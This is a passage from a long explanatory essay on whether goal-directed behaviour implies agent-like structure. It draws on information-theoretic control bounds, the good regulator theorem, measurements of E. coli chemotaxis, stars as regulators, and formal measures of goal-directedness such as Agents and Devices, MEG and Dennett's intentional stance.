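The respondent also argued that a system cannot steer without the first ingredient, actions that carry information about the world. Without that information, its actions can succeed only where the same actions would have succeeded anyway, as with the cell that always swam left. The respondent wondered whether contracting one's own muscle was an exception, since it works anywhere and needs no knowledge of the world. It does seem to be one, so the argument applies only to outcomes that no single action can bring about everywhere.

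### The value of one bit

Engineers call a controller *open-loop* if it acts without measuring the thing it controls, as a hand brake does, and *closed-loop* if it measures first. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) works out how much measuring can improve control.

Let $X$ be the state of the controlled system before the controller acts and $X'$ its state afterwards. Let $C$ be the state of the controller, which selects the action. The entropy $H(X)$ is our uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and control reduces it by $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$. The *mutual information* $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $C$ reduces our uncertainty about $X$. The bound is

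$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any single action can achieve without measurement. Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of order.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is short. Once we fix the controller's state at $c$, its action is fixed too, so it works open-loop on the remaining uncertainty about $X$. That uncertainty averages $H(X) - I(X;C)$, and the action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ of it. If we then forget which $c$ occurred, our uncertainty cannot decrease.

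Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and we want it on. The controller can press the switch, which reverses the lamp's state, or leave it alone. If it can't see the lamp, neither choice helps, and the lamp is still on with probability 1/2. With a perfect sensor, it presses the switch only when the lamp is off and removes the whole bit. With a sensor that is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, the lamp ends up off a fraction $e$ of the time, and the controller removes $1 - H(e)$ bits. This is exactly the information that the sensor supplied:

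| Sensor is wrong | Bits gathered and removed | Chance that the lamp ends up on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.189 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

A system can pass the teleological test with very little information, because the test requires only that the outcome be more likely than chance. For example, raising the chance of the outcome from 50% to 60% takes less than a thirtieth of a bit.

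Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome we want. A controller that always left the lamp off would remove just as much entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which can express how bad each final state is.

In Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, the open-loop term is the maximum over every possible starting distribution, not just the value for the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One action moves a ball in room 1 or 2 into room 1 and leaves a ball in room 3 or 4 where it is. The other moves a ball in room 3 or 4 into room 1, but sends a ball from room 1 to room 3 and from room 2 to room 4. Without a sensor, either action removes only half a bit. With a one-bit sensor that distinguishes the first two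 rooms from the last two, the controller can put the ball in room 1 every time, which removes 2 bits, an improvement of one and a half bits. The bound still holds because either action can remove a full bit if the ball is equally likely to start in either of the two rooms which that action empties into room 1.

If the lamp's switch is replaced with a button that turns the lamp on whatever its state, the controller needs no sensor and still removes the whole bit. Touchette and Lloyd call such an action *dissipative*, because it takes many starting states to fewer final ones. It has to push entropy elsewhere, as does forcing Yudkowsky's switch into one position. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom this way, and friction carries the entropy off as heat. So a system can reach one outcome from many starting points without any information about where it started.

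### What the good regulator theorem proves

Some people have hoped to show that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning the two have the same structure. *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of Conant and Ashby's paper and notes that people dispute whether the paper shows what its title claims.

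The theorem concerns a system in state $S$, a regulator that responds with $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. The regulator's aim is to make $Z$ as predictable as possible, so that $H(Z)$ is at a minimum. Suppose that in some state it sometimes does one thing and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, always choosing one of them would make $Z$ more predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is a needless complication. The best and simplest regulator therefore does one definite thing in each state, so that

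$$R = h(S)$$

for some function $h$. This is all that the theorem proves.

It is a stretch to call $h$ a model. A regulator that heats a room when it is cold, cools it when it is hot and otherwise does nothing follows a three-line rule. If a single action works in every state, $h$ is constant, and the regulator's response carries no information about the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, and by its criterion a room that is always at 50 degrees is well regulated.

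Wentworth repaired it in stages. He gave the regulator only partial evidence about $S$ and a utility function to maximise. The best response then depends on the evidence only through the *posterior*, the probability of each possible state given the evidence. Next, he made the regulator choose what to store before it receives its task, like a courier who has to study a map of a town before hearing the address. If the possible tasks are varied enough, any part of the posterior that the regulator discards will matter for one of them, so its memory has to preserve the whole posterior. Such a memory is much closer to what we ordinarily mean by a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stays nearer to the original and proves a version for a regulator that minimises entropy with imperfect knowledge.

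In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. But they stress that the observer imposes this model of the environment from outside and that it might be trivial. This is how they account for the many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

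To climb a gradient, *E. coli* needs to remember only enough to tell whether conditions are improving. The task is always the same, so none of these results requires the cell to have a map of its chamber.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

We can say how much information a bacterium actually uses, because Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured it. They first had to decide which information to count. The cell needs to know how fast the concentration $c$ is changing relative to its current level, so they defined the signal as

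$$s(t) = \frac{d}{dt}\log c(t).$$

Correlating this signal with the cell's movements would be misleading, because a cell's own swimming changes the concentration around it and so produces a correlation even if the cell ignores attractant. To count only the signal's influence on the cell, Mattingly and colleagues measured the transfer entropy from the signal to the activity of CheA, the enzyme that the receptors control.

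They combined three measurements. They tracked swimming cells to learn what signals a cell's movement would produce in a gradient. They then stuck cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration of MeAsp by 10%, and recorded CheA's response in 442 cells, using fluorescent labels on two proteins further along the pathway. Finally, they measured how much CheA's activity fluctuated in 262 cells at constant concentration.

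For a gradient of steepness $g$, measured as the change in $\log c$ per millimetre, the information rate was about $0.22\,g^2$ bits per second. In the gradients tested, concentration rose by roughly 10% to 50% per millimetre, which gives 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second. Knowing for certain whether a run is going up or down the gradient would take one bit per run, or about one bit per second. At 0.01 bits per second, a cell needs 100 seconds, or about ninety runs, to collect one bit.

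This is still enough to make progress. Mattingly and colleagues derived a limit on the average speed $v_d$ at which a cell can climb, given its information rate $\dot I$:

$$\frac{v_d}{v_0} \le F\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\;\dot I}{12\,D_r}}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the swimming speed, $D_r$ measures how quickly collisions with water molecules turn the cell, and $F$ depends on how the cell runs and tumbles. An information rate of 0.01 bits per second allows a typical cell to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. Because of the square root, a quarter of the information still allows half the climbing speed. Mattingly and colleagues measured cells climbing at about 66% of the limit.

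The cells make good use of the information they have, but they collect little of what is available. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much an ideal cell could learn from the random arrival of attractant molecules at its surface. Real cells got at most about 1.4% of this in very shallow gradients of aspartate. The figure rose to about 10% in steeper gradients, where the signal is clear enough for even a poor sensor. Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's own signalling. This contradicts the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, who argued in 1977 that bacteria come close to the physical limit. The work was published in Nature Physics in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

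Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, accepts that the finding is compelling but doubts that the cells need more information. In the simulations he describes, a cell that used all the information from molecule arrivals climbed only a few times faster. He also cites earlier work suggesting that *E. coli* is a generalist that gets a reasonable amount of attractant in any surroundings, rather than the most it could in one particular kind. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) argues that running and tumbling cancels much of the noise through symmetry and averaging over time. Presumably, random errors lengthen runs in the wrong direction about as often as runs in the right one.

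The motors could lose information too. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (Nakamura, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording two motors on the same cell. If the motors tend to reverse together, a shared signal is probably responsible, so an observer can estimate how much information each motor receives without measuring the signal. In three normal cells, a motor's state carried at least 0.1 to 0.4 bits about the molecules upstream, and at most 0.5 to 0.8. In three mutants without the methylation enzymes, it carried less than 0.2. These figures are for a single moment, so we can't compare them directly with bits per second. But the paper estimates that in shallow gradients the receptors have at most about 0.04 bits to pass on at any moment, so the motors probably don't limit the information there.

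### Whether a star contains a controller

For a star, the best candidate for a controller is the rate of fusion. It depends on the core's temperature and changes how much heat the core receives, so we could call it both sensor and actuator. If the rate were instead fixed slightly too high, the surplus heat would build up and the star would probably keep swelling.

The fusion rate in a star's core carries so much information about the core's temperature that we can't rule out the star as an agent for having too little. The rate is an average over an immense number of reactions, so it follows the temperature with hardly any noise. If mutual information between a controller and what it regulates were enough for agency, the core would qualify far more strongly than *E. coli*.

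However, we could equally treat the star as a single system with no controller. Gas in many different starting states settles into a much smaller range of final states, and the star's light carries entropy away. Described this way, the star resembles the lamp with the button, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't require it to have gathered any information. We can't use their framework to choose between the two descriptions because, as with Wallenmaier's measure, we have to choose the controller before applying it.

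The star and the bacterium differ in what their information is about. The rate of fusion carries information about the star's own core, whereas the activity of CheA carries information about a gradient outside the cell. Virgo and colleagues' theorem also covers systems that regulate their own internal state. An observer could therefore treat a star that keeps its core steady as having beliefs about its surroundings, though these would be about as trivial as beliefs can be.

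### The lookup table and the wasp

Garrabrant asked whether we can infer from a system's agent-like behaviour that it has an agent-like architecture. As a first attempt at describing that architecture, he suggested a system that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

An obvious objection is a lookup table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs. It could behave exactly like a chess master without searching. Garrabrant replied that perhaps nobody could produce such a table without using something that does search. He then considered a program that prints every possible table, which is easy to write. One of the tables plays brilliant chess, but a table with a million yes-or-no entries is one of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, so it takes a million bits to specify. Whatever picked it out may have done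 the searching. He therefore looked for the architecture in the program, its causal history, and the process that brought it to our attention.

A bacterium clearly isn't a lookup table of this kind. If it recorded every tenth of a second whether attractant was rising, four seconds of history could take about a trillion ($2^{40}$) forms. A table of responses to all of them would need over 100,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. But if the cell first condenses this history into "rising" or "not rising", the rest of its policy fits in a two-line table, which is small enough that the cell can do without search.

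In the same discussion, a commenter raised the case of *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. In the usual story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and may repeat this dozens of times. The philosopher Fred Keijzer showed in 2013 that the story leaves out some of what the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre found in the original experiments, where some wasps stopped checking after a few repetitions. Even if the story is inaccurate, it raises the question of where the search is when an animal responds mechanically and still gets what it needs.

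The commenter proposed ignoring the wasp's apparent goals and counting the wasp as part of a larger agent. The real agent would be evolution, with survival as its goal. Evolution did the searching, and the places where ancestral wasps lived and died served as its model of the world. If "model" covers anything that carries information about the environment, and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes, then any specific outcome that chance wouldn't produce must come from some search on some model.

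Garrabrant wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone can't produce much more than *Sphex*-like behaviour unless it first produces something that does its own searching. He also asked whether the argument could be made to feel more like a formal proof. As it stands, the conclusion follows mostly from how broadly the commenter uses the two words. The conclusion also means we can infer less about the animal we are observing, since the search may have ended long before that animal was born.

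### Versions that look inside

John Wentworth's version rules out that way of answering. He asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process as distinct parts. The search process, for example, must receive a problem and return a plan, and otherwise exchange almost no information with the rest of the system. He gives no credit for results such as the good regulator theorem, because they show only that a system behaves as if it had a model.

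One reader offered a black hole as a counterexample, since it draws distant matter into a small region and presumably contains no model. Wentworth's problem may need another condition to exclude it, perhaps that actions be specific to the starting situation. Someone else suggested a pathogen that leaves a whole population coughing. Another commenter replied that a pathogen that doesn't evolve isn't robust, because immune systems and vaccines will eventually stop it. A pathogen that does evolve brings back the question of whether natural selection has a model and a plan, which the same commenter found the most confusing case.

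Modelling and planning may not need to be distinct parts. One reader argued that for any program that separates them, we can construct another that gradually improves a plan, eventually reaches the same result, and never stores its best model anywhere. The second program would usually need more computation, and the reader thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient programs have to separate the two.

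Alex Altair of Dovetail tried in 2024 to state it in a provable form. He considers policies that perform well across a whole class of environments, and limits the length of their descriptions. The limit excludes lookup tables, which get longer with every situation they have to cover. One can then ask whether the remaining policies have the structure of an agent. Dovetail points out that a negative answer would also be useful, because it would mean that a system can be reliable in many environments without being an agent, and AI systems of that kind might be safer to build.

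### When capable agents must have a model

The strongest proofs so far cover the model but not the search. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that has to choose well after many different changes to its environment, given information about each change. They proved that if the agent always does nearly as well as possible, someone who sees its choices can work out an approximate causal model of the environment, showing which variables affect which. The proof assumes that no single choice is best in every case, and that the agent's choice affects its score without altering the other variables that matter, as when someone bets on the weather.

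Richens, Everitt and two colleagues dropped this last assumption in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The environment's rules stay the same, and the agent can get from any state to any other. For any goal in a large class, including goals with many steps, it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent.

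To see how the proof works, suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pulls, "the door opens more than $k$ times" and "the door opens $k$ times or fewer". A good agent will choose the first goal when $k$ is small and switch to the second at about $k = 70$. We can therefore estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which it switches, and by repeating this for other actions we can recover the rules of the whole environment. The estimates are more accurate when the goals are longer and the agent is more competent. The method doesn't work for an agent that looks only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's behaviour need not reveal a model of its environment.

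These are advances on the good regulator theorem, since a constant response would fail. But "contain" here means someone can extract the model by asking the right questions. A giant lookup table that met the conditions would also contain a model in this sense, so the result doesn't show that a system has the distinct parts Wentworth wants.

*E. coli* doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. We can't give a cell a new goal without altering it, it doesn't reverse its rule when the effects of running and tumbling are reversed, and it doesn't seem to look further ahead than the current run. The theorems therefore leave open whether it has a model.

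There is some evidence that the bacterium does have a model. Nakamura and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that the sensory pathway carries out Bayesian filtering, combining past signals into something like the probability that the cell is now swimming up the gradient. If so, the chemistry holds roughly the information that a good regulator should use, according to the first stage of Wentworth's repair. But this model is very small, because it covers only the cell's current direction.

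This makes the bacterium a hard case for any strong claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. If climbing a gradient counts as agent-like behaviour, the claim seems false of the cell, because as far as we know the cell doesn't search. We could save the claim by counting evolution as the searcher, by accepting almost any internal state as a model, or by requiring success at a much wider range of tasks. The last option seems the most promising, but it abandons the respondent's definition, under which a bacterium clearly qualified as an agent.

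We can be more confident of a weaker conclusion, that information about the gradient is reaching the cell's motors. In a gradient that supplies 0.01 bits per second, a typical cell climbs at about 4% of its swimming speed. By Mattingly and colleagues' limit, a cell that runs and tumbles as this one does needs at least about 0.004 bits per second to climb that fast. An observer who knew nothing about receptors or CheA could therefore infer that the motors were receiving information, and roughly the minimum rate, but not what sort of mechanism was carrying it.

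## When describing a system by its goal adds to physics

We often describe things by their goals because, as Braithwaite pointed out, this lets us predict what they will do without knowing the mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this predictive usefulness the standard for whether something has a goal.

### The lectern

In *True Believers* (1981) and other works, Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. In the *physical stance*, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume it will do what it was designed to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it runs on springs or a chip. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails and we have to go back to the physics.

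In the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. People who play chess against a computer do this when they expect it to save its queen, though few of them know anything about its circuits.

We can describe anything by its goal, even the lectern in a lecture hall. In Dennett's example, we could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay where it is, and so does the lectern. But we already knew it would stay, so we gain nothing by giving it a belief and a desire.

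This suggests a test. Describing a system by its goal adds something if it lets us predict what the best rival description can't, or can predict only with more resources, such as a longer description, more measurements or more computation. A utility function that merely copies the behaviour fails because specifying it takes as much information as it saves. To apply the test, we have to say what the rival description is, and the mathematical versions of Dennett's idea differ mainly in which rival they use.

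### An agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system that receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a utility function and predicts the outputs that would maximise it, apart from occasional mistakes. Let $M_d(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over many possible devices, and $M_g(y \mid x)$ the probability averaged over many possible goals. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

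$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Describing a falling stone as an agent works poorly, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat can be described as either a device or an agent, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play well without looking ahead. This network is much easier to describe as an agent that wants to win than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

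To see how the calculation works, suppose a biologist tests ten chemicals, already knowing which of them a strain of bacteria can live on, and records whether the cells gather near each one. The goal description is that they gather near food and nowhere else, with an unknown error rate that could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If $m$ of the $n$ results match the goal, the formula that Orseau and colleagues use gives

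$$M_g = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{m}}.$$

The device description gives each chemical its own response, unrelated to the others. Each result then has a probability of 1/2, so $M_d = 2^{-n}$ for $n$ chemicals, or 1/1,024 for ten.

| Results that match the goal | $M_g$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1/11 | 98.9% |
| 9 of 10 | 1/110 | 90% |
| 8 of 10 | 1/495 | 67% |
| 7 of 10 | 1/1,320 | 44% |
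| 5 of 10 | 1/2,772 | 27% |

Now suppose nine of the ten chemicals match, and the biologist tests each one ten times and gets the same result every time. The odds change to about 67,000 to 1 in favour of a device. Under the goal description, the ten mismatches are random slips, but they all come from one chemical, and the device description can be fitted to that pattern. Adler found exceptions like this in *E. coli*, which can live on glycerol but ignores it.

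If we allow the goal one exception, with each chemical equally likely to be the exception, the odds change again, to about 26 million to 1 in favour of an agent. So the result depends heavily on how elaborate we allow each description to be.

Orseau and colleagues found the same thing in their experiment, where a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In one run, it headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device description fitted this run better if they assumed a single fixed goal, but the agent description fitted far better when they allowed the goal to change. Taking an inefficient route mattered less. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classed as an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. One that ran in circles was classed as a device by more than 200 million to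 1.

When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. This means only that the device description fit the moves better than the other description. Both fit poorly, since treating each move as a roll of a fair four-sided die makes the moves about twenty times as probable as the device description does.

Computation also raises a difficulty, similar to the one that led Kosoy to include it in her measure. If we count only the length of a description, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of a general planning program, because a device can contain that program and a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to run. But they don't penalise agent descriptions for the time spent planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To offset this,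 they propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by counting their length twice, which seems somewhat arbitrary.

### How well a utility function predicts decisions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal with chance. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, it is

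$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the system has when it makes the decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy for each achievable level of expected utility. It therefore includes agents of every level of competence and assumes nothing about them beyond their expected utility. MEG finds the policy in this set that best predicts the actual decisions and measures how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess does.

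Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent mouse. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the cheese a probability of $2/(2 + \tfrac12) = 0.8$. This fit gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. In bits, 0.19 is about 0.278, the same as the reduction in bits per choice from a goal with 80% accuracy in the 1,000-choice example.

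The score doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, and it is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that someone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. They made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and calculated the best policy's score each time. The score was 37.8 for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. It mostly fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have succeeded, making success weaker evidence of steering. They describe the score simply as falling, but it rose slightly at the last step. When they searched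 for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal and so still looked strongly directed towards that part.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result relevant to whether a bacterium aims for food or for fitness. If a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, and nothing else connects the decisions to the later outcome, then the system's highest score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its highest score for the later one. For example, if swimming affects how many descendants a cell leaves only through the food it reaches, the cell must look at least as directed towards food as towards descendants.

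But MEG leaves out the rival description that Dennett's test needs. If we give the lectern two options, staying and moving, and a utility of 1 for being where it is, it gets the highest possible score. A star does too if we treat its fusion rate as a decision and a steady core as the goal. A bacterium that goes up the gradient on 60% of its steps scores only about 0.02 per step. The measure is still useful for systems we already have reason to think make decisions, and MacDermott and colleagues describe it as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. They also warn that it depends heavily on which variables we choose. MEG would give a high score to the rock that happens to fit a pipe, and they suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

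### Beliefs that change consistently

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know how a system works inside. They ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs, not whether a goal improves our predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only partial evidence about the state of its surroundings.

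Their interpretation assigns a belief $\psi(m)$ to each internal state $m$, where a belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states of the world. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The system's output $\omega(m)$ must also be the best action for its belief:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

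where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the decision problem.

Suppose a swimmer contains a dial, which we interpret as the probability that its current run leads up a gradient. Its sensor reads "rising" 60% of the time on the way up and 40% on the way down. If the dial starts at 0.5, it should move to 0.6 after one "rising" reading and 0.69 after two. A dial that jumped to 0.9 after one reading would be inconsistent with the belief that the sensor is right 60% of the time, but it might fit other beliefs, such as that the sensor is right 90% of the time.

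The beliefs don't have to be true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. The same applies to the magnetic bacterium in the wrong hemisphere, since swimming along the field would be sensible if the field still led down. But Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, so a real cell with noisy chemistry would probably fail their test.

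Later work found that a consistent interpretation is too easy to find. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) considered only what a system does, and looked for an imagined environment and a goal that together make that behaviour optimal. They showed that every system has at least one such pair, and that any deterministic behaviour has a pair for which nothing else would be optimal. It is enough to suppose the system believes that any departure from what it does would permanently ruin its chances of reaching the goal. This is much like Shah's contrived utility function, except that most of the contrivance is in the beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full mathematical treatment.

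They present this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, since being optimal for some goal doesn't make a system's behaviour distinctive. Orseau and colleagues could reply that they give such contrived goals a low prior probability. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the choice of prior even more important.

McGregor and colleagues also found that the beliefs we can ascribe to a rational agent may differ from an onlooker's. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. If its first attempt succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If the first attempt fails, it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell the rooms apart, and the first attempt succeeds 90% of the time. It should still choose B, because if it is in room X, it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certain to be in room Y, although an onlooker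 would put the probability of room X at 90%.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these interpretations to a result in control engineering about when a controller must contain a model of what it controls. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs, and they use a doorstop to show how little this can mean. A doorstop has only one state, so the beliefs we attribute to it never change, however complicated they are, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. They think many systems lie between the two, but they don't yet have a measure that would place a bacterium on this scale.

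Consistency is therefore a minimum requirement. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to determine which systems are worth describing by their goals, which was Dennett's question. *Math for AI safety* still treats defining "goal" and "belief" in a way that makes them measurable as an open problem for mathematicians.

### What a goal predicts about stars and bacteria

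Astrophysicists describe the inside of an ordinary star with four equations, which cover its mass, the balance of pressure and gravity, how it produces energy and how that energy gets out. Given the star's mass and composition, and the properties of hot gas and nuclear reactions, these equations largely determine how big, bright and hot it is.

Someone who said that the star wants to stay in balance could predict that it will recover from a squeeze. The equations predict this too, along with how long recovery will take and when it won't happen. When helium ignites in a degenerate core, for example, the heating runs away, whereas someone relying on the goal would expect the core to correct the surplus heat. The goal might still help someone who doesn't know the equations, but "hot gas expands and cools" is just as short and also shows where to expect exceptions, namely in matter that doesn't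 expand when heated.

For bacteria, "moves towards attractant" is more useful than any goal we could give a star, but "attractant" just means a chemical that the cells move towards, so to predict anything we need to identify the chemicals in some other way, for example as sugars and amino acids that the cells can live on. The same goal then applies to cells with different receptors. *E. coli* detects aspartate with one receptor and serine with another, and a biologist who knows about neither receptor can still predict that it will swim towards both chemicals.

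The prediction can hold even when the wiring differs. In *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, CheY with a phosphate attached makes the cell run, whereas in *E. coli* it makes the cell tumble. *B. subtilis* still swims towards food, because attractant also has the opposite effect on CheA. A biologist who knew about the difference in CheY but assumed that the rest of the wiring was the same would wrongly predict that *B. subtilis* swims away from food.

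However, a rule that doesn't mention a goal, "tumble less when attractant has been rising", covers both species and is about as short. These cells are therefore borderline cases, like the thermostat. Describing the goal is more useful when we include organisms that move differently. Some marine bacteria back up instead of tumbling, and an amoeba crawls towards a chemical by comparing concentrations at different parts of its body. The tumbling rule doesn't apply to them, but "gets to food" still gives roughly the right prediction.

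Stars also reach the same kind of balance in different ways, since some fuse hydrogen by one set of reactions and others by another. But the same equations describe them all, with different reaction rates put in. No comparably short piece of physics predicts that both a swimming bacterium and a crawling amoeba will reach food.

With a full molecular model of *E. coli*, a biologist could predict more about the bacterium than from its goal. They could predict that the cells swim towards D-fucose and ignore glycerol, how quickly the cells adapt, and that a mutant without CheR can't climb a chemical gradient. The biologist wouldn't need the goal to predict what a particular cell will do.

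### The perfect predictor

Taken further, this seems to imply that nothing is an agent. Suppose someone knew the position of every particle and could calculate the future instantly. Describing a bacterium or a person as having a goal wouldn't help them predict anything more. If a system has a goal only when describing it that way is useful, then nothing would have a goal for this observer.

Dennett considers this objection by imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. They watch an investor order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict every movement of the investor's fingers and vocal cords. But the investor could have placed the same order through many other movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world, even though all their predictions are correct.

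*Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it point by point, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of its examples is a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white squares, with some of the dots wrong. As with the record of 1,000 choices, the saving depends on how many are wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, whereas the corrections take about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. At 50%, the picture is noise and the pattern saves nothing.

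This is a good answer to the worry that goals exist only for ignorant observers. A perfect predictor may not need the pattern, but it is still there in what the cells do. The same argument applies to a star, though. Martians who followed every nucleus in a star without noticing its pressure would also miss a real pattern, and pressure isn't a goal. So to show that a system has a goal, we need a real pattern that we can describe more briefly, or use more easily, by mentioning a goal.

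Dennett also accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data. The patterns fit the data with different errors, yet both people might make money by betting on what comes next, and he thought there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues think the patterns that let an observer interpret a system as having beliefs are real.

### Choosing a frame of reference

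Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer has to make several choices before anything can count as an agent. They start from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat having a goal and adapting as separate conditions, which makes four conditions in all. They call a set of choices about these conditions a *reference frame*.

One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. In their example, from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which we might count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Another choice is what counts as the source of an action. If a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could call falling the wall's action, but it seems better to trace the fall to the ball or its operator. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the answer depends on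 which variables we include.

For goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. We could say that this temperature is its goal, or even that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Adaptation also depends on what we count as a change, because a fixed policy like that of *E. coli* still gives different outputs for different inputs.

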